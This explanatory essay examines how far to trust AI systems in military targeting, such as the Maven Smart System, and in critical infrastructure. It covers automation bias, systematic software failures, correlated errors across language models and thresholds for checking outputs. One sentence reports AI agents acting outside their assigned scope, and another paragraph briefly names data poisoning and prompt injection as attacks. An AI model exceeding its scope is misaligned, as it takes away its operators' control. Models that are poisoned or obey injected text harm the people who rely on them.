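# How far to trust AI systems in military operations and critical infrastructure

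## What it means to trust an AI system the right amount

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out possible targets in drone video, rank ways of striking them and steer uncrewed vehicles. Companies that run power grids, railways and waterworks use it to forecast demand and advise on control settings. All such software is sometimes wrong, and its errors can kill people or cut off an essential service. So the people in charge have to decide how far to rely on it, and they can err by acting on output that needed a check or by discarding output that was correct.

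Research on this decision is older than modern AI. It started with autopilots, plant controllers and alarms, which follow rules that a person wrote. Most current AI systems instead learn their behaviour from data (machine learning). *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that much of the research on trust deals with the older, rule-following automation. The vocabulary of that research still fits AI systems well, but applying its numerical results to them requires more caution.

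### The systems in use in 2026

The Maven Smart System is the US military's flagship AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and its main software integrator is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how people use it. Feeds from many sensors and databases (179 sources at US Central Command in 2024) flow into a single map. Image detectors, models that find and label objects, scan satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm recommends and ranks the assets that could strike it, and shows each one's time to strike, distance and fuel needs. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

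Analysts also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Analysts ask questions in ordinary language, and the models search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used this way. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their military products, and Anthropic went to court over it. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply their own technology to classified networks.

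According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. CSIS also says the platform speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. This comparison shows a large gain in efficiency, but it doesn't measure how often Maven marks the wrong object.

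Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. The same questions of trust arise with chatbots on military networks, uncrewed trucks and aircraft, and AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. They also arise in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as power plants, pumps and railways. AI tools there forecast load, flag machines likely to fail, and suggest or adjust settings.

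### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is an operator's expectation that a system will do its task correctly in an uncertain situation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a much-cited review, treats trust as the attitude of a person who faces "uncertainty and vulnerability" and expects a machine, or another person, to further their goals. Vulnerability matters because someone who loses nothing when the system fails has no need to trust it.

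An operator relies on a system when he acts on its output, whether or not he checks it. People tend to rely on what they trust, but not always. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated aid but have no time to switch it on. The opposite case is at least as worrying in a command post, where an analyst with too many alerts may act on some that he doubts because he cannot check them all. How much operators say they trust a system is therefore a poor guide to what they will do under a heavy workload.

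A system's reliability is the probability that it performs its task correctly under stated conditions, per use or per hour. It depends on those conditions, so a detector has one reliability in the desert in daylight and another in a forest under snow. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand.

Many models attach a probability, called confidence, to each output, such as 0.9 beside a yellow box. Engineers also use the word "calibrated" to describe this confidence. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of the boxes it marks 0.9 are right, but nothing guarantees that. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, cite a US Air Force targeting model with a supposed success rate of 90% and a real one nearer 25%. An operator who takes such a model's scores at face value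 will trust it too much, but one who knows its record can discount the scores and so keep calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. Trust can also be miscalibrated when a model's scores are accurate and the operator ignores them.

### A worked example

Suppose an image detector searches drone video for missile launchers. It examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers and 900 are ordinary trucks. It flags 90 of the launchers and 90 of the trucks. The 10 launchers it doesn't flag are misses, and the 90 trucks it flags are false alarms.

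Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 90 out of 180, or 50%. Over all the vehicles it is right 900 times in 1,000, so a brochure could truthfully call it 90% accurate while every second box on the screen surrounds a truck. (A detector that never flagged anything would also be 90% accurate here.)

In a district where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the same detector flags 9 of the launchers and 99 of the 990 trucks if its error rates stay the same. Recall and accuracy are still 90%, but precision drops to 9 in 108, or about 8%. Only the base rate, the share of vehicles that are launchers, has changed.

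### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its terms for three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on a system too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let its output bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting a system that would have helped. Abuse occurs before operators start using the system, when designers automate a function and managers install it without due regard for the effect on human performance. Operators are then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

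The classic cases of misuse and disuse come from older automation rather than AI. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Disuse can also lead to deaths. Konaev and colleagues report an estimate by RAND researchers that a convoy with soldiers in the lead truck and uncrewed trucks behind would expose 37% fewer soldiers to risk than current practice. A commander who refuses a sound system of that kind puts more soldiers at risk than necessary.

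The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors, is an example of abuse. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that the US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, so when investigators find an operator's mistake, its cause may still lie in the system's design.

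They also identified a common cause of disuse, which the launcher example illustrates. Designers often set the trade-off between misses and false alarms without considering the base rate. In the second district, eleven out of twelve flags are false, so an operator there may well stop looking at them, including the nine that are right.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission), like the pilots in one simulator study who shut down a working engine because an automated alert reported a fire. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the automation did not flag it (an error of omission).

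With the launcher detector, striking a flagged truck is an error of commission. Driving a convoy past one of the ten unflagged launchers because the screen showed no box is an error of omission. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing prompts anyone to look. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes the same problem in the review of nuclear safety cases. A reviewer takes the lack of a flag as evidence that all is well, when the tool may simply have missed a problem because of its detection limits or gaps in its training data.

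Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, the rejection of correct automated advice. Konaev and colleagues report evidence that people prefer human forecasts even though algorithms generally forecast better. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. However, Konaev and colleagues also cite findings that people overtrust machines in emergencies, under stress and when multitasking. Combat brings both high stakes and high stress, so neither finding alone predicts whether a given crew will overtrust a system or reject its correct advice.

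An AI system's advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. The absence of an alert also counts as advice, because it tells the operator that nothing is there.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The system helps: the crew finds a launcher | Disuse, often from algorithm aversion: the crew dismisses a real launcher |
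| Advice is wrong | Misuse, often from automation bias: the crew strikes a truck or overlooks a launcher | The operator catches the error: the truck goes free |

How often operators agree with a system is a poor measure of how well they use it. In the first district, an operator who accepts all 180 flags makes 90 mistakes, and so does an operator who rejects all 180. The two kinds of mistake have very different consequences, but neither operator adds any judgement to the machine's. A person in the loop is only worth having if they can tell some of the bad flags from the good ones.

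### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See list calibration, the match between trust and a system's capability, as one of three properties that trust needs to guide reliance well. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse.

Resolution is how finely trust follows changes in capability. Suppose an operator works in both of the districts above and expects about 30% of flags to be right in each. That is close to the average for the two districts, but far too low for the first, where precision is 50%, and far too high for the second, where it is 8%. The operator's trust has poor resolution because it hardly changes between the districts despite the large difference in precision.

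Specificity is whether people trust a particular function at a particular time or the machine as a whole. A Maven user might have good reason to trust its vehicle counts in clear imagery but no reason yet to trust a language model's reading of enemy intent, even though both appear in the same interface. Capability also changes with fog, jamming or a software update. If a vendor replaces the language model, operators' experience with the old one no longer justifies trusting the system's answers, even if the interface stays the same.

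Lee and See distinguish three bases for an operator's trust in a system: its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). They add that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. Many machine learning models are opaque even to expert users, which largely prevents operators from judging them by their process. Operators then have to rely more on the performance record, and the value of that record depends on the conditions under which it was collected.

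### Who does the trusting

The operator judges each output, but a commander seldom sees the raw output and relies on the operator's judgement of it. Lee and See call this "meta trust", meaning trust that another person's trust in the automation is appropriate. Balis and O'Neill describe a related transfer of trust from a person to a machine. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes (again, not AI), its parachute regiments lost confidence. The army restored it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. This was a rather good test because the supervisor's own safety depended on the result. Few AI vendors face a similar test. Balis and O'Neill also expect this kind of trust to weaken as systems spread and fewer users know the people who built them.

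The buyer decides how far to trust a system, often before anyone has used it in the field. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack are design problems rather than operator problems, and that fielding a system largely determines the conditions for overseeing it. ARI therefore wants certification before the contract award, to establish where a system can be trusted and where it is most likely to fail. Even if certification would miss some flaws, the point about timing is reasonable, because training operators cannot remove a flaw in a system the buyer has already accepted.

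Regulators decide how far to trust an AI system on behalf of people who will never see it. They are also starting to use AI tools themselves. Stein worries that a safety reviewer who routinely reads an AI tool's output before forming his own view could lose his independence too gradually to notice.

### Why high trust is the wrong target

Trust is an attitude, so a designer can raise it without improving the system. Lee and See cite work on target cueing in which more realistic images increased both trust and reliance. Sharper graphics would thus make users trust the launcher detector more, but half its flags would still be wrong. Much defence writing nevertheless treats trust as something to build up. Konaev and colleagues describe a US military that wants machines as "trusted partners" and research programmes that try to build trust into the system. This reflects a sensible worry that soldiers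 who distrust a good tool will leave it switched off. Lee and See instead advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and they allow that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice if its users can understand it.

Some critics would stop using the word "trust" for AI. They argue that trust implies a partner with motives who could betray it, and software has no motives. They think people should engineer AI for accountability and hold humans responsible for its failures. Balis and O'Neill keep the word but use it to mean only expectations about performance, with no assumption about motive. This narrower meaning is enough for an operator's purposes, and it leaves responsibility with people.

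Justified reliance is a better goal than a feeling of trust. It means acting on an output when there is evidence that the system performs that function well in those conditions, and checking more when an error would be more serious. An operator's feeling of trust is useful only to the extent that it leads to justified reliance.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrating trust presupposes that someone can know whether the output was correct. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the fog with a storm coming. A tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The tool was right about distance, but distance was not the hiker's main problem. They argue that calibration works where the options and outcomes are known, and that researchers have stretched it to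 decisions where they are not.

The objection applies to some parts of a system like Maven much more than to others. A yellow box either contains a launcher or doesn't, and someone can often find out which afterwards. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can be checked by tomorrow night. Error rates can justify relying on outputs like these. But nobody can check in the same way whether striking the launcher now is the best course of action, so a commander also has to ask whether the software ranked the options by the right criteria.

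## How AI failures differ from hardware failures

A performance record justifies reliance only if past failures help predict future ones. They usually do for pumps, motors and radios, and engineers base many reliability calculations on this. AI systems fail for different reasons, so the same calculations can be badly wrong for them.

### How engineers calculate hardware reliability

Random failures come from wear or chance damage, and identical units fail at different times. Out of a hundred pumps from one production line, one may seize in March and another two years later. Nobody can predict which pump will fail next, but the group's failures are regular enough for the owner to plan around.

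Engineers usually summarize hardware reliability with the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is the total number of hours a group of units has run divided by the number of failures. If 100 pumps run for 1,000 hours each and have 10 failures in total, the MTBF is 10,000 hours. If the failure rate is constant, the probability that a pump runs for t hours without failing is e^(−t/MTBF). That probability is 99% for 100 hours but only 37% for 10,000 hours, so nearly two in three pumps fail before reaching the MTBF, which people often misread as a lifespan.

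A machine's failure rate is constant for only part of its life. New units fail fairly often because some have manufacturing defects. The rate then falls and stays low for years, until parts wear out and it rises. Engineers call the graph of this rate against age the bathtub curve, and a mean time between failures (MTBF) normally describes its flat bottom. Owners therefore run equipment in before they depend on it, and replace parts before the rate starts to rise.

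A spare can make a system of ordinary hardware very dependable because identical units fail at different times. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 1,000 uses, and one failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail, both will fail in 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 of uses, or once in a million. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* attributes the success of hardware redundancy to the independence of failures caused by physical wear, and cautions that it doesn't immediately follow that redundancy will work as well for software.

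Software doesn't wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning they come from a flaw in design, code or training and recur whenever the triggering input recurs. Every copy of the program has the flaw, and how often a copy fails depends on how often its users, or their enemies, supply an input that triggers it. Two well-documented cases show how this works, though neither system used AI.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

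On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot air defence battery was on duty but never fired.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. To follow a missile, the system processed radar returns only from the range gate, a small area where it predicted the missile would appear next. It calculated that area from the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert before using. Its 24-bit registers could not hold the converted number exactly, and the resulting tiny error grew with the count.

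After one hour the clock was wrong by 0.0034 seconds and the range gate was 7 metres off. The gate was 55 metres off after 8 hours and 137 metres off after 20 hours, about the point where the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Its clock was wrong by 0.34 seconds and its range gate was 687 metres off, so the radar looked for the Scud in the wrong place.

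Nothing in the battery had worn out, even though the fault got worse the longer the system ran. Any other Patriot with that software would have had the same error after the same number of hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and removed the error. The designers had built the Patriot to fight slower targets over Europe and to move every few hours, and under those conditions the flaw hardly mattered. It became dangerous when the Army put batteries in fixed positions and left them running.

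The Army already knew about the problem. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after 8 hours, and by 16 February it had corrected the software. But officials assumed that other users didn't run their systems for so long, and they never calculated when tracking would fail. On 21 February the Army warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. An instruction to reboot every few hours would have kept the battery working until then.

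### The UK air traffic failure, 2023

NATS, which runs air traffic control over the United Kingdom, uses software to extract the UK part of each flight plan for its controllers. On 28 August 2023, the software and its backup both stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving a single plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs what happened.

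The plan complied with international rules. A European processing centre had added waypoints to it, as it routinely does. The NATS software looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace and rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep bad data from reaching controllers.

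The backup then took over, received the same flight plan, made the same error and disconnected itself too. It had its own power supply, data feed and room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the manufacturer told the reviewers that the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware faults. It would probably have done that well, but it offered no protection against a flaw in the shared software.

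When engineers restored the connection, a message queue sent the same plan again and the software shut down again. This continued until the manufacturer's engineers identified the message to remove. NATS did not call them for more than four hours. Staff could enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, when a busy hour brings around 800. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the reviewers put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

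The software had processed over 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination of waypoints. The plan that contained it was certain to make both the main system and its backup fail. An owner who treated the 15 million earlier successes like a pump's running hours would have expected the backup to make such a double failure almost impossible.

Although the failure was expensive, the design did keep it safe. The software stopped, raised an alarm and passed no bad data to controllers, and the reviewers found no reports of safety incidents resulting from the failure.

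### What machine learning adds

In both cases investigators found a specific flaw. NATS had even required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer's programmers had missed the logic needed to do so. Developers often have no such requirement to check a learned model against. Nobody can write rules that define a missile launcher from every angle, in every light and under every kind of camouflage, so developers supply labelled examples instead. The examples give the correct answer only for the cases they contain, so the model's behaviour in other cases depends on whatever pattern it happened to learn.

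A model therefore inherits the gaps in its training data. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that industrial sites find it difficult to capture safety-related edge cases. A well-run plant spends little time in dangerous states and so produces little data about them. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI in infrastructure can deal with uncertainty that fits a statistical pattern but struggles with cascading failures and crises outside its training assumptions. A model may also get worse without being changed. If a factory alters its process, the new readings no longer resemble the training data (a distribution shift), and predictions that used to be good become unreliable.

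A model given an input unlike anything in its training data will usually still produce an answer, and may be overconfident in it, as the Air Force targeting model was. Large language models can also invent plausible but false statements (hallucinations). CISA and its partners conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

These wrong answers seldom come with a fault signal. A seized pump stops moving water, and the NATS software raised an alarm. By contrast, when an image detector misses a launcher, the screen looks the same as it would over an empty field, and the detector goes on to the next frame at its normal speed. Conventional software can fail silently too, as alarm software did before the 2003 blackout in North America. But when a learned model misclassifies an image, its computer has no malfunction to report, because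 it has carried out every calculation correctly.

An opponent can also cause AI failures on purpose. An enemy doesn't control when a pump wears out, but one who knows which inputs fool a detector can present them when it matters most. A failure rate measured without an opponent is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a war. In a report on AI as national infrastructure, ARI (2026) lists attacks that exploit AI's differences from conventional software, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. CISA adds prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read.

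Updating a model is also less predictable than replacing a part. A replacement bearing should behave like the old one, and a mechanic can measure whether it fits. Retraining a model changes numbers throughout it, so an update that fixes one error may introduce another on inputs the old version handled well. Large language models also usually include some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. The weakness is still systematic, because every copy has it, but it appears only in some runs. If an operator repeats a failed query once and gets a good answer, the problem may still be there.

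In 2026, AI agents have also taken actions outside their assigned scope, a type of failure that engineers never had to account for in hardware reliability theory.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly separate components. Even if only a small share of failures are common-cause, they can remove most of the benefit of a backup.

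If the two units each fail once in 1,000 uses, and 10% of each unit's failures have a cause that also disables the other, shared causes disable both units once in 10,000 uses. The remaining failures are independent and coincide less than once in a million uses, so they barely add to this rate. The pair therefore fails about a hundred times more often than it would if all failures were independent. If 60% of failures are shared, the pair fails about 6 times in 10,000 uses.

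In general, if p is the probability that a unit fails and s is the share of its failures that also disable the other unit, both fail with probability sp + ((1 − s)p)². With p at 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Share of failures in common | How often both units fail | Improvement over one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | about 11 in 1,000,000 | about 90 times |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 10 times |
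| 60% | about 6 in 10,000 | about 1.7 times |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | none |

A single unit would fail 10 times in 10,000. If 60% of those failures come from causes that both units share, a second unit would prevent only four of the ten. A third unit exposed to the same causes would prevent almost none of the other six. Once most of the remaining risk comes from shared causes, money is better spent on removing those causes than on more spares.

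Two copies of the same AI model, given the same input, share nearly all their systematic failures, so they belong at the bottom of the table. Two different models built by different people are harder to place.

### Whether separately written programs fail separately

In the 1970s and 1980s, many engineers hoped that programs developed independently would fail independently. If several teams wrote a program from the same specification, a voter could compare the outputs and accept the majority answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson directly tested whether such failures were independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

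Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately from a specification that had been debugged in an earlier experiment, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran the 27 finished programs on one million randomly generated cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

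Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would lead us to expect only about 127 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults were mostly subtle errors of reasoning. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is true in pure mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification. Some parts of a problem are probably harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

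The experiment was small, with student programmers, one task and programs of about 1,000 lines or fewer. Knight and Leveson did not claim that multiple versions are useless, and their tables show a benefit. An average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while a randomly chosen pair would have failed together on about 13. A second program therefore made failure about 50 times rarer, roughly what the formula gives for a 2% share of common failures. If the programs had failed independently, it would have made failure almost 2,000 times rarer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, which similarly concluded that several versions can improve reliability considerably without being independent.

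It is much harder to establish how independently two highly reliable programs fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliabilities that life-critical systems need. Joint failures would be so rare that testers could not expect to see enough of them. A safety case that multiplies two small failure probabilities together may therefore rest on an assumption that nobody could check.

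### Whether different AI models fail separately

The student programmers had different educations, whereas developers train large language models on overlapping collections of public text and sometimes build several models on the same base. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the resulting errors have in common. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

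One study compared every pair of models on multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 33% and about 13%. Models shared wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also did so more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. Buying the two best models on the market may therefore be a poor way to get two independent answers.

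This 60% should not go into the redundancy formula. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models had already got wrong, whereas the formula requires the probability that the second model fails when the first one does. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that combines how often a pair errs together with how often it then chooses the same wrong answer. The 60% figure is directly useful for judging cross-checks. When both models are wrong, an operator who compares their answers is warned if the answers differ but falsely reassured if they match.

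Later studies also suggest that joint errors are common. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, about 2.25 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above about 95%. The statistical uncertainty is wide because there are only 17 such problems, but the newest models, including GPT-5.5, still failed together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often went to a popular wrong answer.

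Forecasts show the same pattern, which matters to intelligence staff who might ask several models for a second opinion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would add much more to each other's judgement than these three models did. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that many of the high-risk errors made by groups of three models were unanimous, so a rule such as "call a doctor if the models disagree" would not have caught them.

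All this evidence comes from language models answering written questions. It doesn't show what share of their failures two image detectors or two electricity demand forecasting models would have in common, and I know of no basis for applying the language model figures to them.

The cause of the overlap is also uncertain. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that models may err together because they learned from similar text, because some questions are misleading, or because the answer key is wrong. A faulty answer key would make a group of models look wrong when they were right.

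AI systems from different vendors may still fail in the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, and cites a study in which combining code-writing models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their failures were independent. It recommends measuring how much the models' failures overlap, and measuring again whenever either model changes.

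A check that works on a different principle is likely to share fewer failures with the model than a second model would. A vibration sensor can break, for example, but a language model's misreading of a maintenance log won't cause it to. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare AI output with other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. They also want AI-enabled processes to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

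### How far the contrast with hardware holds

Hardware has design flaws and common-cause failures too. A flood can disable both pumps in a basement, and a badly designed valve will stick in every plant that installs it. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They add that hardware designers don't rely on simple redundancy to deal with such flaws. Designers look for common causes systematically and change the design to remove them or make them rarer. Owners of AI systems can do much of the same by checking which data, base models, sensors and networks the main system and its backup share.

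Software also has advantages over hardware in testing. Knight and Leveson ran their million tests on fifteen computers between May and September 1984, and estimated that the tests corresponded to about twenty years of operational use. Engineers can't put twenty years of wear on a pump in that time without changing the test conditions. Developers can run an image detector on huge numbers of recorded frames before anyone relies on it, and run each new version on the same frames to see what has changed.

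Software repairs can also be quick and complete. Correcting a flaw in software fixes every copy that receives the update, whereas replacing a worn bearing fixes only one pump. After the 2023 failure, NATS installed filters to keep the same circumstances from stopping the system again. The Army corrected the Patriot's clock error in five days, then took ten more to get the new software to Dhahran, a delivery that a modern network could make in minutes.

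These advantages are considerable, but they depend on someone noticing the failure. NATS knew within seconds that its software had stopped, whereas a crew may never learn that its detector missed a launcher. Correcting a learned model is also less certain than correcting a line of code, because retraining may change its behaviour on other inputs, so the new version needs its own testing. Fast distribution also means that a bad update can put the same new flaw into every vehicle or control room on the same day, whereas a bad batch of bearings fails a few at a time and gives the owner some warning.

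## Deciding how much error a use can bear

No AI system will be free of systematic failures, so the owner of a power plant or the commander of a targeting cell has to decide how much error the job can bear. It is best to decide this before looking at any product, because buyers who have seen an impressive demonstration are tempted to fit the requirement to what the product can do.

### Stating the decision

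The first step is to write down the exact task. "Detect threats" is too vague, because people could disagree about whether a given output was an error. "Flag missile launchers in daylight drone video of this province, for an analyst to review within ten minutes" is specific enough to test. Using the system at night, or without the analyst, is a new task and needs a new decision.

The buyer then has to work out how much damage each kind of error would do, whether anyone could undo it, how much time there is to check an output, and how well people do the task now. The table gives rough answers for two uses. The 30-day warning in the maintenance example comes from a fictional case in the guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025.

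| | Maintenance alert for a generator | Nomination of a target for a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Warn 30 days before a likely failure | Propose a vehicle in drone video as a target |
| Harm from a false alarm | A crew replaces a sound part | A strike kills the people in a truck |
| Harm from a miss | The generator stops without warning | A launcher survives and fires |
| Can anyone undo it? | Mostly, for the price of parts and lost output | No |
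| Time to check | Days | Minutes or less |
| Present performance | Breakdowns and needless replacements under the current schedule | Analysts' own error rate on the same video |

Buyers often neglect the last row, perhaps because few organisations measure their own people's errors. Without that measurement, a buyer may reject a system for mistakes that staff make more often. Comparing the system with staff helps a buyer decide whether to adopt it, but even a system that outperforms people may need checking, because the decision to act on an output unchecked depends mainly on how much harm an error would do.

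### A threshold rule

Suppose an operator has an output on the screen and can either act on it now or check it first. Let p be the chance that the output is right, r the share of errors that a check would catch, C the cost of acting on an error, and V the cost of checking. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. A check removes a share r of that cost, so on average it saves (1 − p) × r × C. The operator should therefore act without checking only if

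(1 − p) × r × C < V

or, rearranged, only if p is greater than 1 − V/(r × C).

Only the ratio of C to V matters, so V can be set to 1. Suppose a check catches 80% of errors (r = 0.8). If an error in a maintenance alert costs ten times as much as a check (C = 10), p must be above 87.5% to justify using the model unchecked. For a strike nomination with C = 1,000, p must be above 99.875%, which means fewer than one wrong nomination in 800. These costs are illustrative, but they show how the same model could be accurate enough to use unchecked for maintenance alerts but far from accurate enough for strike nominations.

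For a flag, p is the detector's precision. The launcher detector's precision in the first district was 50%, far below both thresholds.

Unflagged vehicles need a separate calculation. In that district, the detector left 820 vehicles unflagged, and 10 of them were launchers, so leaving a vehicle unflagged was correct 98.8% of the time. With the same r and V, a second look at unflagged vehicles is worthwhile if the harm from missing a launcher is more than about 100 times the burden of a check.

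If a launcher may drive off while an analyst checks the video, V, the cost of checking, should include the expected loss from its escape. Raising V from 1 to 20 lowers the threshold for a strike nomination from 99.875% to 97.5%. People under pressure can easily overestimate the harm from delay, which is a good reason to agree on V and C in advance, with people who won't be in the room when the target appears.

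The rule only determines whether a check is worth doing, not whether the checked system is safe. If 99% of strike nominations are right, 10 in every 1,000 are wrong. A check with r = 0.8 catches 8 of these, and the commander still has to decide whether the remaining 2 wrongful strikes are acceptable. A poor check also lowers the threshold, to 99.5% when r = 0.2, because a check that catches little is worth less. It is usually better to improve a poor check than to skip it.

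Sometimes nobody can check an output before acting on it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The commander must then either act on an unchecked output or not act. If B is the benefit of acting on a correct output, acting is better on average only if p is greater than C/(B + C). With C at 1,000 and B at 100, p must be above about 91%. This threshold is lower than 99.875% because checking is no longer an option, and it depends heavily on the benefit the commander claims for a successful strike.

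### What the arithmetic leaves out

The law can require a check even when the expected benefits of skipping it outweigh the expected harm. The law of war, for example, obliges attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. Infrastructure owners have similar obligations under safety regulations and their licences.

Some people also hold that no error rate would make it acceptable for a machine to decide to kill, so better test results would not answer their objection. According to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, asked journalists in October 2026 whether machines should be allowed to target and kill human beings, and said that the UN Secretary-General treats this as a "moral red line".

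Other harms, such as the loss of an ally's cooperation, are nearly impossible to quantify, and a single figure for C would hardly capture them. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident could lead an allied country to restrict American bases or overflights. He added that this gives adversaries a reason to trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

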